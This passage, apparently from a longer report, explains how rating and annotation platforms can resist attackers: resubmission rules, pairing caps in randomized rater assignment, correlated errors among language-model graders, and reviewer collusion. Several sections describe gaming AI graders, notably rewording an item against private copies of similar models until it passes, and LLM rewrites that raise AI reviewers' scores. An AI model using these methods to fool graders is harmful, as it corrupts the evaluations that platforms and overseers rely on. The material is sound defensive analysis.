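A resubmitted item can go back to its first raters. ACL Rolling Review does this with revised papers where possible, unless the authors give a reason for wanting new reviewers. In the example, returning the item lowers its chance of passing on the second try from 10.5% to 7.5%, even if the rater doesn't remember it, because someone who rejected it once is probably strict.

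The rule works only if the first rater is still available. Under ACL Rolling Review's guidelines, organisers should make room for a paper by moving others off a busy reviewer, or write to a reviewer who has left the pool. An annotation platform with thousands of items a day can't do that by hand, and a patient attacker can wait until a strict rater has left. The rule also hurts honest submitters if the first rater made a mistake and won't admit it.

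Sending revised items back to the same rater can also restore the attacker's control. An attacker who has found a lenient rater can submit a new bad item as a revision of the old one and be sure of getting the same rater. Courts make a comparable exception for related cases, and in western Texas such cases kept going to the sought-after patent judge after the district had switched to random assignment. ACL Rolling Review forbids authors to submit a completely new paper as a resubmission. An annotation platform would need the same rule, and should probably never send a follow-up to a rater who approved the earlier version.

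When a rejected item is resubmitted, the platform can show the earlier verdict to the new rater, or withhold it and count it in the final decision. In the randomised trial reported in *Prior and Prejudice* (2020), 133 novice reviewers assessed 19 papers, and those told that another venue had rejected a paper scored it 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale. This bias is useful against an attacker, but it equally affects an honest submitter who has corrected the fault. Some researchers surveyed for *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) said that they or a close collaborator had substantially revised a paper and then received word-for-word copies of the old reviews. As a compromise, ACL Rolling Review shows new reviewers the earlier reviews only after they have submitted their own.

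Counting old verdicts without showing them avoids this bias. Under the rule in the table's last row, a rejected item needs two approvals in a row to pass, and each further rejection increases the number of approvals it needs. With unlimited tries, the bad item has only a 0.105 / 0.895 ≈ 11.7% chance of passing. A good item that 90% of raters would approve is certain to pass eventually, but may need several attempts. The rule's weakness is that a corrected item keeps the rejections its faulty version received.

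Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review*, simulated a conference that counted old reviews alongside new ones for up to five rounds. This mainly reduced the amount of reviewing and only marginally improved the quality of accepted papers. The best policies were strict in the first two rounds and more lenient after that, because authors tended to give up on weak papers early and most of the papers still being resubmitted were good. That reasoning fails against an attacker, who keeps resubmitting an item because it is bad, so an annotation platform should not relax its standard in later rounds.

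**Detecting near-duplicates.** To apply either of these rules, the platform has to recognise an item that has been submitted before. ACL Rolling Review requires authors to link to the earlier version and rejects the paper without review if they don't. It treats a paper as new only if the topic is so different that the old reviews are irrelevant. An annotation platform can't rely on an attacker to declare a resubmission, so it has to search for similar items.

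Rewording text now takes very little effort. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a whole paper and an AI-written review of it, and had it rewrite the paper from a single prompt, with no human involved. The rewrites raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average. They weren't meant to evade a duplicate search, but an attacker could use the same method for that. A search loose enough to catch such rewrites will also link many innocent items, since honest answers to the same question resemble one another.

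**Limiting submissions.** If each try goes to one newly drawn rater, a cap of three tries limits the attacker's chance of success to 28%. This holds whether or not the platform recognises a resubmitted item, provided the cap covers everything the submitter sends. Zhang and colleagues found that a cap on rounds reduces the reviewing load but also shuts out some good papers that were unlucky. In their model, the cap doesn't deter authors who already know how good their paper is. An author who would have resubmitted indefinitely uses all the allowed tries.

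ACL Rolling Review limits both resubmissions and submissions. A paper with the lowest overall score can never be resubmitted, and one with the next-lowest must skip a cycle. Since October 2026, authors have also been limited to 20 submissions each, with at most five as first author. People can easily evade such caps where accounts are free, which is presumably why the service also requires detailed author profiles and penalises account manipulation. Similar caps may also be too low for an honest contractor who submits hundreds of items a week.

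Submitters could also be charged a fee for each retry. *Hidden Actions and Hidden Information in Peer Review* (2025) models a journal where a rejected author can pay for a fresh evaluation that ignores the first. In the 100-rater example, a retry is worth 10.5% of the value of an approval for a bad item, and 90% for a good item that 90% of raters would pass. A fee between those two amounts would discourage the attacker and leave honest submitters willing to pay. But this only works if both value an approval about equally, and an attacker with a lot at stake may value it far more.

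The platform could also raise the standard for every submission. Zhang and colleagues use the term *resubmission gap* for the difference between a conference's official standard and the quality it accepts when authors can keep resubmitting. If two raters must both approve, the bad item has a 1.1% chance of passing on each try and a 10.5% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. However, 19% of good items also fail on their first attempt.

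Resubmissions also take up raters' time, whether or not the work is good. *Science Utopia?* (2026) simulated academic research using language models. Allowing resubmission there produced 788 repeat submissions on top of 432 first ones. Real queues may differ considerably, but the result suggests that repeats can outnumber new work.

Counting earlier rejections protects the draw more than the other rules do, as long as the platform recognises a resubmitted item. The limit per submitter is needed for cases where the platform doesn't recognise it.

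### Average leniency and shared blind spots

Random assignment reduces targeting but does not make lenient raters stricter. In the example, bad items that nobody is steering towards a particular rater pass 10.5% of the time both before and after the platform introduces random assignment. To lower that rate, the organisation has to retrain or remove lenient raters. If it corrected five of the ten lenient raters, the rate would fall to 7.75%.

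The majority figure of 3% also assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that all 100 raters are equally strict but share a blind spot for confident medical language. One bad item in ten is written that way, and each rater passes those items 60% of the time and other bad items 5% of the time. Any single rater still passes 10.5% of bad items overall, so the two pools look the same on that measure. But a majority of three now passes 7% instead of 3%, and a majority of nine does no better. An attacker who discovers the blind spot and writes every item to exploit it gets 65% of them past a panel of three. Random assignment makes no difference here, because every rater has the same blind spot.

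### Model graders

Shared blind spots are a particular concern when the raters are language models. Baumann and colleagues compared human and AI reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They generated new AI reviews for 60 of its papers and measured how similar the reviews of each paper were. AI reviews were 8.7% more similar to each other than human reviews were. AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. The AI scores were also higher, averaging 7.3 for one model and 6.1 for another, compared with 4.3 for people.

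The similarity figure measures how alike the reviews are in content and wording, and two reviewers can raise the same points but reach different verdicts. Agreement among the AI reviewers would be welcome if they were right, but on 8,015 papers with at least one human and one AI review, Baumann and colleagues found that human scores predicted the conference's final decisions better than AI scores did.

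Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors directly. Nine models from seven developers answered questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges have an average correlation *φ* between their errors, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent votes. With *k* = 9 and *φ* = 0.391, that comes to 2.2. The panel was right 72% of the time, against about 94% if the same models had erred independently. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on 9.1% of items. By the same formula, three of these models would be worth about 1.7 votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6.

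Choosing models from different companies did not solve the problem of correlated errors, since each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in their random training seed, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Its ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent votes.

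Kohli estimates that human panels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, about twice as many as the models. Kohli sampled ten labels per item from the pooled human answers and didn't follow the same people from item to item, so the estimate may miss some of the errors they share. Some of the models in Kohli's panel are now well out of date, and newer ones may be less alike.

Model graders create one more problem for random assignment. An attacker with access to the same or similar models can test an item privately, reword it until it passes, and then submit it once, so a limit on resubmissions won't stop them. Including a randomly drawn person in each panel helps, but two models with the same blind spot will outvote that person. When the person rejects an item, the platform would do better to draw a second human rater than to count the rejection as one vote in three.

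## Capping the chance of any one pairing

A uniform draw ignores differences in skill among the eligible raters, which matters when some can judge the item better than others. A question about children's drug doses, for example, would go to a skin specialist as often as to a paediatrician. Best-match routing would favour the paediatrician, but an attacker who controls the match score could then choose the rater. A capped draw is a compromise in which the platform favours better-matched raters but never lets the probability of any one pairing exceed a fixed cap. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes how to do this for conferences.

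### The linear programme

Let *s*ᵢⱼ be the match score of item *i* with rater *j*, and *x*ᵢⱼ the assignment probability of that pairing. Each item needs *ℓ* raters, and no rater can take more than *k* items. The platform looks for the probabilities that maximise

Σᵢ Σⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ

subject to three constraints:

- Σⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ = *ℓ* for every item, so that each item gets its full number of raters
- Σᵢ *x*ᵢⱼ ≤ *k* for every rater, so that nobody gets too much work
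- 0 ≤ *x*ᵢⱼ ≤ *Q* for every pairing, where *Q* is the cap

The maximised sum is the expected total match score. The problem is a linear programme because the unknowns appear only in weighted sums, and standard software can solve very large linear programmes exactly.

Setting *Q* = 1 gives ordinary best-match routing. With a lower cap, a pairing's probability stays at or below *Q* however high an attacker pushes its match score, because the score does not appear in the last constraint. The organisers can also set a separate cap for each pairing, for example a lower one where the rater and submitter have worked together.

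The cap *Q* can't be lower than *ℓ*/*N*, where *N* is the number of eligible raters and *ℓ* is the number each item needs, because the probabilities for one item must add up to *ℓ*. One conference in the tests by Jecmen and colleagues had 24 reviewers and needed three for each paper. A cap of 0.1 was impossible there, since 24 × 0.1 is 2.4, which is less than three.

### A three-by-three example

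Suppose three raters each judge one of three items, with these match scores:

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Item B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Item C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The best fixed assignment gives A to rater 1, B to rater 2 and C to rater 3, for a total score of 3. Anyone who knows the match scores can then predict who will judge each item. With *Q* = 0.5, an item can go to its best match at most half the time. Several tables of probabilities are equally good under this cap, and the most even of them is:

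| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Item B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Item C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The best matches contribute 3 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 to the expected score, the neighbours 4 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the far corners 2 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.1. The total is 2.1, so the cap lowers the expected match score by 30%.

### From probabilities to an assignment

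The platform needs a lottery over whole assignments, in which every outcome respects the limits on work and every pairing has the probability given in the table. Drawing a rater for each item separately can break those limits. In the example, separate draws would give each rater exactly one item only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, one rater would get two or three items and another would get none.

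Such a lottery exists for any table that satisfies the constraints on raters per item and items per rater. Birkhoff and von Neumann proved this for square tables whose rows and columns each add up to 1, and Jecmen and colleagues use a later generalisation. Their sampling procedure draws one assignment from the lottery without listing all the outcomes:

1. Start at any entry strictly between 0 and 1. Move through other such entries, alternately along a row and along a column, until the path closes into a loop.
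2. Mark the entries of the loop alternately plus and minus. Adding an amount to every plus entry and subtracting it from every minus entry leaves all row and column totals unchanged.
3. Work out how far the entries can shift before one of them reaches 0 or 1. Let *α* be the largest possible shift in one direction and *β* the largest in the other.
4. Shift by *α* with probability *β*/(*α* + *β*), and otherwise shift by *β* in the opposite direction.
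5. Repeat until every entry is 0 or 1.

In the example, the loop might consist of the four entries for items A and B with raters 1 and 2. The sampler can raise A1 and B2 (item A with rater 1, item B with rater 2) by at most 0.25, because A2 and B1 start at 0.25 and fall by the same amount. It can lower A1 and B2 by at most 0.5. It therefore raises them to 0.75 with probability 0.5/0.75, or two thirds, and otherwise lowers them to 0. The average value of A1 is still ⅔ × 0.75 = 0.5, as in the table. Two more rounds settle all the other entries. With a suitable choice of loops, the sampler produces the best assignment a third of the time, each of the three assignments that swap two raters a sixth of the time, and each of the two that move all three raters a twelfth of the time.

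The procedure always finishes because each round fixes at least one more entry. It can always find a loop because each item's probabilities add up to a whole number, so an item with one fractional entry must have another. If a rater's expected workload is fractional, say 1.5 items, the path might be unable to continue from that rater. The algorithm then lets the path jump to another rater with a fractional workload and shifts work between the two.

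### What the cap costs in match score

With a large pool, the cap reduces match quality much less than in the example. Jecmen and colleagues tested it on reconstructed match scores for the ICLR 2018 conference, with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers. Each paper needed three reviewers, and each reviewer could take up to six papers. At *Q* = 0.5, the assignments reached 90.8% of the best possible total score. The reviewers could have written 14,610 reviews and the papers needed only 2,733, so a paper that lost its best match could probably get another reviewer who was nearly as good. A medical queue with three doctors is closer to the three-by-three example.

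A good average could still hide a few papers with very poor matches. Jecmen and colleagues therefore also solved a version of the problem that maximises the expected score of the worst-served paper. With a cap of 0.5, that score was 92.7% of its value without a cap. (Whether a lower match score leads to worse judgements is a separate question.)

They also simulated a reviewer who bids on only one paper to try to get it. Under best-match routing, the reviewer with the eighth-highest text match for a paper never got it without bidding and always got it with a dishonest bid. The reviewer ranked 100th got it with such a bid more than a quarter of the time. The cap kept every success rate at or below 50%, but it occasionally raised the rate slightly for reviewers with very low matches because it spreads each paper over more people.

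*Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026), a paper on collusion among strangers, summarises the loss from capping as 5–15% of assignment quality. A single range is of limited use because the loss depends on the cap and on how many good substitutes the pool contains.

### Several lenient raters at once

A pair cap limits each pairing separately, so it may do little to stop an attacker who can use any of several lenient raters. In the three-by-three example, another table that scores 2.1 gives item A to rater 1 or rater 2 with probability 0.5 each. If both are lenient, item A always goes to a lenient rater, although neither pairing exceeds the cap.

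The same problem arises in the earlier pool of 100 raters, where 10 lenient raters pass 60% of bad items and the rest pass 5%. If an attacker raises the chance of assignment to each of *m* lenient raters to the cap *Q*, and strict raters share the remaining probability, a bad item judged by one rater passes with probability 0.05 + 0.55 × *mQ*, up to 60%.

| Cap | One lenient rater at the cap | Two | All ten |
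|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 54.5% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 32.5% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 16% | 27% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 16% | 60% |

The last column is a worst case, since it is hard to write an item that matches ten particular people best. But an item could do so without effort by the attacker if the lenient raters share a specialty. To guarantee 10.5% against an attacker who can use all ten, the platform would have to lower the cap to 0.01. With 100 raters, that cap makes the draw uniform, so the match scores no longer have an effect.

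*When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li et al., 2026) derives a similar limit for authors with several allies among the reviewers. If each of *m* allies is independently assigned the author's paper with probability *π*, the chance that at least one gets it is 1 − (1 − *π*)ᵐ. To keep that chance below 10%, *π* can be at most 2.6% for an author with four allies and 0.55% for one with 19. A pair cap can enforce these limits, but it would have to be set far below 0.5.

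A *group cap* solves the problem more directly. If *G* is the set of raters whom the platform suspects of leniency, it adds the constraint

Σⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ ≤ *g* for every item, summing only over the raters in *G*.

With one rater per item, the left side is exactly the chance that the item goes to someone in *G*. In the pool of 100, a group cap of 0.2 on the ten lenient raters limits a bad item's chance of passing to 16%, however the attacker shapes the item. The match scores still determine how the other 80% is divided among the strict raters.

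The suspected raters must still be assigned their share of the work, so the group cap *g* can't be lower than that share. If everyone in the pool is equally busy, ten suspected raters out of 100 do 10% of the work, and a group cap of 0.1 gives every item exactly a 10% chance of going to one of them. In the three-by-three example, raters 1 and 2 do two thirds of the work, and capping them together at two thirds lowers the best expected score from 2.1 to 1.97. A platform can set a lower group cap only if it gives the suspected raters less work.

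A rater doesn't have to be simply in or out of the group. In an appendix, Jecmen and colleagues weight each assignment probability by the organisers' estimate that the reviewer would be dishonest about that paper, and limit the weighted sum. For leniency, the natural weight is *p*ⱼ, the chance that rater *j* passes a bad item. The constraint becomes

Σⱼ *p*ⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ ≤ *μ*,

and with one rater per item the left side is the bad item's chance of passing. The platform can then choose the risk it will accept and let the programme find the best match scores within it. This application to leniency is an inference from the mathematics, and Jecmen and colleagues did not test it. It also depends on good estimates of *p*ⱼ. A lenient rater whom nobody has noticed counts as strict in the weighted sum, so only the pair cap limits their chance of getting the item.

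### Keeping two lenient raters off the same panel

In the pool of 100, a majority panel of three with one lenient rater passes about 6% of bad items, but a panel with two lenient raters passes 38%. The platform's main aim is therefore to avoid putting two lenient raters on the same item.

Each rater's probability of assignment doesn't by itself determine how often a bad item passes, because the result also depends on how often lenient raters are assigned together. Suppose two lenient raters each have a probability of 0.5 of joining a panel, and everyone else is strict. If the sampler placed them independently, both would join a quarter of the time, and a bad item would pass about 13% of the time. If it always chose exactly one of them, a bad item would pass 6% of the time.

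Jecmen and colleagues showed when a sampler can avoid assigning a paper more than one reviewer from the same group. They divided reviewers into groups that don't overlap, such as people at the same university, and added up each group's assignment probabilities for a paper. The sum is the average number of reviewers the paper gets from that group. If it is at most 1, a modified sampler can ensure that the paper never gets more than one. No sampling method can ensure this when the sum is above 1.

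As the modified sampler builds a loop, a path that reaches a paper from a reviewer in one group leaves through another reviewer in the same group if possible. This moves probability within the group, so the group's total for that paper doesn't change. If no such reviewer is available, the sampler moves probability to or from another group, but stops before either total passes a whole number. A total that starts between 0 and 1 therefore ends at 0 or 1.

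To apply this to leniency, the platform could put all suspected raters in one group and set *g* to 1 or less. This is again an inference, since Jecmen and colleagues were considering closely connected reviewers. In their ICLR test with *Q* = 0.5, keeping apart the members of randomly formed groups of 15 did not lower the match score. With only three groups of 811 people each, the assignments still reached 99.1% of the score possible without the separation. The score could fall further if many of the suspected raters share a specialty, because the programme then can't assign two of the best-matched people to one item.

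An organisation might prefer to forbid specific pairs of raters, such as Ana with Ben and Ben with Carla, while still allowing Ana with Carla. Jecmen and colleagues proved that finding the best assignment under arbitrary limits on pairs of raters is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The platform can instead merge overlapping pairs into one group, which also forbids some harmless pairs such as Ana with Carla, or it can discourage the listed pairs without forbidding them.

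### Using the randomness that a plain cap wastes

The linear programme maximises the match score within the cap, and its objective does not reward spreading probability any further. *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (Xu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a tiny conference. Subject A has three papers and three reviewers, and subject B has two of each. Every paper needs one reviewer, and the match score is 1 within a subject and 0 across subjects.

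Subject B has only two suitable reviewers per paper, so *Q* must be at least 0.5 to avoid poor matches. In subject A, the platform could give each reviewer a probability of one third without worsening the matches. But the programme scores that no higher than a table that gives each paper two possible reviewers at 0.5 each, and the usual solvers tend to return that table. An attacker in subject A then succeeds half the time instead of a third. The three-by-three example has the same flaw, since the table that gives item A only two possible raters scores as well as the even one.

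Xu and colleagues' remedy, *Perturbed Maximization*, keeps the constraints and replaces the objective with

Σᵢ Σⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ *f*(*x*ᵢⱼ),

where *f* is concave, meaning that each further bit of probability on the same pairing earns less than the one before. One choice is *f*(*x*) = *x* − *βx*², where *β* is a number between 0 and 1. In subject A, two reviewers at 0.5 each earn a paper 1 − *β*/2, and three at one third each earn 1 − *β*/3. The even split now wins. In the three-by-three example, a small *β* likewise selects the even table.

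The size of *β* determines how much match score the platform will give up for more randomness. With *β* = 0.1, extra probability on a pairing whose probability is already 0.9 counts for only 82% as much as it would if that probability were 0. If workload limits don't interfere, the programme will therefore move some probability from the best-matched rater to any rater whose match score is at least 82% as high, and none to raters whose scores are far below that.

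Xu and colleagues compared this method with the plain cap on data from two conferences, using assignments that reached 95% of the best total match score. The match scores came from reviewers' bids for AAMAS 2015 and from text comparisons for ICLR 2018. The figures below use the quadratic form of *f*.

| | AAMAS 2015, plain cap | AAMAS 2015, Perturbed Maximization | ICLR 2018, plain cap | ICLR 2018, Perturbed Maximization |
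|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of any pairing | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Highest probability for each paper, averaged over papers | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Pairings with some chance of happening | 2,501 | 28,108 | 3,648 | 7,122 |
| Solving time | 1.4 s | 4.1 s | 21.5 s | 86.9 s |

The number of possible pairings rose elevenfold at AAMAS and nearly doubled at ICLR, which makes it harder for a submitter to guess who judged an item. Protection against steering improved much less. An attacker who could choose the most favourable pairing had the same chance of getting it as before at AAMAS and a slightly higher chance at ICLR. For a randomly chosen paper, an attacker's best chance fell by only three to six percentage points. A platform worried mainly about targeting gains more from lowering *Q* than from adding the concave objective.

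The small increase at ICLR comes from the type of match score. Xu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, their method is very likely to do at least as well as the plain cap on every measure of randomness and on match score. One condition is that the scores take few distinct values. AAMAS bids took four, but the text comparisons at ICLR produce a continuous range with few exact ties, so extra randomness has to lower the match score. Annotation platforms that record skills as "basic", "good" or "expert" would be closer to the AAMAS case.

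The ICLR figures don't fit the earlier ones. In a linear programme of this kind, each equal tightening of the cap lowers the match score by at least as much as the previous one. If a cap of 0.5 retains 90.8% of the match score, as Jecmen and colleagues found, a cap of 0.9 should retain at least 98.2%, not 95%. The two teams probably used different match scores or settings for the same conference. Before choosing a cap, a platform should run the programme on its own data, which takes only seconds or minutes at this size.

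### Large conferences and current use

Xu and colleagues report that by 2023 the artificial-intelligence conference AAAI had used the plain cap in several years, and OpenReview, a widely used conference management system, had built it in. NeurIPS adopted Perturbed Maximization in 2024. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2024) report that its assignment achieved 98% of the best total match score, and that the most likely pairing had a probability of 0.90. The number of possible pairings rose from 62,916 to 191,266. To stop randomness from producing many poor matches, the organisers also required at least as many pairings above each of several match-score thresholds as the plain cap would have given. An annotation platform could use the same rule to protect items that need an expert.

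A cap of 0.90 is a weak defence against targeting. In the pool of 100 raters, it lowers the success rate of an attacker with one lenient rater from 60% to only 54.5%. The NeurIPS organisers chose to stay close to the best match scores because this was their first randomised assignment.

The programme committee used summary statistics to pick the final assignment from twelve candidates, three drawn under each of four settings. This is harmless if nobody chooses with a particular pairing in mind. But a pairing with a probability of 0.5 appears in at least one of three draws 87.5% of the time, so an insider who could choose freely among the draws could largely defeat the cap. A platform that uses the cap against insiders should fix its settings first and then draw once.

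Each setting took about four hours on a server with 112 processor cores and used up to 350 gigabytes of memory. *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster method called RAMP. It replaces the curved objective with a series of straight segments, which turns the problem back into a linear programme. It also keeps only the 1,000 best reviewers for each paper and the 1,000 best papers for each reviewer. In a test with 20,000 artificial papers, the straight segments cut the running time from about four and a half hours to 18 minutes.

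RAMP also adds penalties to its objective for assigning one paper to reviewers who have written papers together, so it can handle overlapping relationships that non-overlapping groups can't represent. The sampler helps by moving probability between past co-authors where it can, much as the group-based sampler does. This feature reduced the number of co-author pairs assigned to the same paper from 199 to 26, and the match score and running time hardly changed. A platform could try a similar penalty on pairs of raters who tend to pass the same bad items.

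Cui and colleagues compared the methods on the artificial conference, which had 22,000 reviewers. All the randomised methods used a cap of 0.9.

| Method | Running time | Match score, relative to the best | Possible pairings | Pairs of co-authors on one paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best match | 10 min | 100% | 80,000 | 163 |
| Plain cap | 10 min | 99.9% | 103,576 | 172 |
| Perturbed Maximization | 29 min | 98.0% | 779,680 | 150 |
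| RAMP | 18 min | 97.4% | 537,266 | 21 |
| Earlier method with explicit diversity and anti-collusion rules, no randomness | 4 h 48 min | 98.5% | 80,000 | 0 |

The plain cap took almost no longer than best-match routing and lowered the match score by a thousandth, so neither time nor match quality gives most platforms a reason to go without at least a loose cap. The artificial data may make all the methods look better than they are, since reviewers with nearly equal scores are easy to substitute for one another. Cui and colleagues tested RAMP on artificial and past data, and do not report using it at a live conference. They mention that NeurIPS used the quadratic objective with *β* = 0.1 again in 2025.

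### When items arrive one at a time

An annotation platform that assigns items as they arrive must choose a rater for each one before it knows which items will follow. Under the plain cap, when an item needs one rater, the platform gives the best-matched rater a probability of *Q*, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. With *Q* = 0.2, the five best matches get 20% each.

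The attacks on text matching described earlier moved most colluding reviewers into a paper's top five, which would guarantee them the paper if it went to its five best-matched reviewers. Under this rule, the same manipulation gives one rater a 20% chance of getting the item. The cap applies to each draw separately, so an attacker who can resubmit the item five times, with a fresh draw each time, has a 67% chance of reaching the chosen rater at least once.

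When items are assigned in a batch, the sampler can meet every rater's workload limit and every assignment probability at once. *Lossless Online Rounding for Online Bipartite Matching (Despite its Impossibility)* (2021) gives a small example in which no method can do this for items that arrive in sequence. Suppose four raters can each take one item. The first item must go to rater 1 or rater 2, with probability 0.5 each, and the second to rater 3 or rater 4, also with probability 0.5 each. The two items can occupy four possible pairs of raters, so at least one pair will be busy at least a quarter of the time, however the platform links the two draws. If the third item can go only to a rater in that pair, the platform can place it at most three quarters of the time, even if its target probabilities add up to 1.

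If the platform handles the remaining quarter by sending the item to whoever is free, that person may have a much higher chance of getting it than the cap allows. An attacker could cause the shortage by flooding the queue to keep the strict raters busy. Any backup draw should therefore count towards the same caps.

A safer rule is to draw from the full table whether or not the raters are busy, and let the item wait for the person drawn. This keeps the probabilities exact, but some items will wait longer than others. If an item can't wait, the platform can draw from the raters who are free, but a cap of 0.2 then requires at least five of them for a single verdict and 15 for a panel of three. With fewer, the platform has to hold the item or knowingly loosen the cap.

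A low cap on the probability of each pairing limits the attacker and also makes the arrival problem easier. *Online Matching* (2024), a survey of the mathematics, reports that a platform can meet the probabilities almost exactly when each pairing's probability is small, because any single busy rater then has little effect.

Small batches avoid most of these difficulties. The platform can collect items for an hour, solve the linear programme for them together, and draw one complete assignment. In 2020, Jecmen and colleagues needed 41 seconds for the whole ICLR problem on an eight-core computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, and 45 seconds when they also kept groups apart. Batching also lets the programme reserve a scarce expert for the item that needs one most, which isn't possible when each item is assigned on its own. For most annotation work, exact caps are probably worth an hour's wait.

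## Raters who collude with submitters

A lenient rater may not know that an attacker is using them, but a colluding rater takes part in the attack knowingly. The colluding rater therefore passes the agreed item every time, whereas the lenient raters in the pool of 100 pass a bad item only 60% of the time. A colluding rater can also tell the submitter how the queue works. Most research on such deals concerns conferences, where many reviewers are also authors and can trade favourable reviews. On annotation platforms, the submitter is more likely to pay the rater money.

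### How strangers make a deal

*Looking for Bidding Teammates*, a preprint from September 2026, examines collusion between reviewers who have never met, whereas earlier studies assumed that colluders were colleagues who already trusted each other. Reviewers post offers in WhatsApp groups, in Telegram channels and on X, naming a conference and usually a research area. Each partner agrees to bid on the other's paper and to give it a high score if assigned to review it. Bids are worth trading because they strongly influence who reviews what. *A Dataset on Malicious Paper Bidding in Peer Review* (2022) quotes a figure of 77.4% for the share of assignments at AAAI 2021 that went to reviewers who had bid positively on the paper. Conflict-of-interest checks are based on shared employers and joint papers, so they don't stop strangers from being assigned each other's papers.

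The preprint models the deal as a game with four stages:

1. **Recruitment.** A reviewer posts an offer, which the organisers might see and punish.
2. **Exchanging paper numbers.** One partner has to go first, which gives a stranger proof of the plan. In the model's default settings, this is worth the risk if at least 57% of the people who reply are genuine.
3. **Bidding.** Each partner bids on the other's paper. Bids are private, so neither can check that the other has done it.
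4. **Reviewing.** A reviewer who gets the partner's paper either inflates the score or reviews honestly.

If the partners will never deal with each other again, the arrangement should collapse. Suppose the author who receives an inflated review gains 100 points, and the reviewer who writes it loses 35 through effort and expected punishment. If both partners inflate their reviews, each gains 65 overall. But a reviewer's own paper depends on the partner's review, and nothing the reviewer writes can change that review. Reviewing honestly therefore leaves the reviewer 35 points better off whatever the partner does, even if a good review is worth 1,000. Both partners can foresee this, so neither has a reason to bid, reveal a paper number or post an offer.

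The offers exist all the same, and *Looking for Bidding Teammates* attributes this to repetition. Authors see every review of their own paper, so they know whether an assigned partner delivered. Major conferences have deadlines every two or three months, and the recruitment group survives from one to the next, so its members can name and exclude a cheat. If each partner cooperates until the other is caught cheating, the deal holds when

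*δ* ≥ *c*/*b* + *a*/(*ρb*).

Here *δ* is how much a colluder values the next round relative to this one, *b* is the value of an inflated review, *c* is the cost of writing one, *a* is the cost of using up a bid, and *ρ* is the chance that the bid succeeds. The preprint sets *δ* at 0.85 and *a* at 2% of *b*, and its tests of defences imply that *c* is about 35% of *b*. If two bids in three succeed, the right-hand side is 0.38, well below *δ*, so the deal holds.

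Effort is part of *c*, and language models have reduced it. In a simulated population, 68% of people could sustain collusion when they wrote the reviews by hand, 92% with help from a language model, and 95% when the paper's author wrote the review for them. The first figure ranges from 52% to 87%, depending on how much the value of a publication varies between people. Approving an annotation item takes one click, so effort gives a platform little protection. Detection can still stop collusion. With a penalty worth five inflated reviews, the formula predicts that collusion can't last once each inflated review has more than an 11.3% chance of being caught. In the simulated population, it broke down at 7.9%.

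### What the colluders gain

*Looking for Bidding Teammates* simulates a conference that has 9,000 reviewers and accepts a quarter of its 6,000 submissions. Trading reviews with one partner raised a paper's chance of acceptance from 25.0% to 28.2%. The gain peaked at 4.8 percentage points in groups of four, since members of larger groups compete for the same three reviewer places on each paper. When 5% of reviewers colluded using the most sophisticated strategy, 70 honest papers were rejected that would otherwise have been accepted. Organisers who looked only at averages would not notice this, because the papers accepted instead were almost as good, and the average quality of accepted papers fell by only 0.002 standard deviations.

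The four kinds of detector tested in the simulation also did badly. They looked for odd bids, tight clusters of bidders, authors who bid on each other's papers, and reviewers assigned to papers outside their usual field. Each could wrongly flag up to 5% of honest reviewers. Their *F*₁ scores, which combine the share of flagged people who were colluders with the share of all colluders who were flagged, never exceeded 0.322, where 1 is perfect. The best detector found 23% of the colluders, and 47% of the people it flagged were innocent.

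That ceiling rose to 0.567 against the simplest colluders when the organisers could investigate 10% of honest reviewers, and to 0.416 when colluders placed many decoy bids, which made them easier to spot. Against colluders who combined decoys, larger rings and manipulated match scores, no detector exceeded 0.228 at any setting. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings from Paper Bidding* (Jecmen et al.) reports similar difficulty with two realistic sets of bids. When ten colluders bid on all of each other's papers, no algorithm produced a list that overlapped with the true group by more than 31%.

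A second preprint from September 2026, *CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), follows collusion through to the review scores. It simulates a small conference with and without colluders. Language models played 140 reviewers, with profiles drawn from real researchers, and judged 100 synthetic papers. In the honest version, all reviewers bid according to interest and expertise. In the version with colluders, about a fifth or about half of the 92 reviewers who had papers of their own also received instructions to help partners in rings of two or three. The papers, the reviewers' expertise and the assignment rule stayed the same.

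Collusion raised the share of targeted papers assigned to at least one partner from 28–30% to 72–77%. Partners scored those papers about two points higher on a ten-point scale than honest reviewers did. The conference-wide average score rose from 4.34 to 4.47 with the smaller group of colluders and to 4.72 with the larger. The detectors often flagged shared expertise as collusion. One flagged 89 of the 140 reviewers, including 16 of the 18 colluders, but it had flagged 17 of the same 18 people when they behaved honestly.

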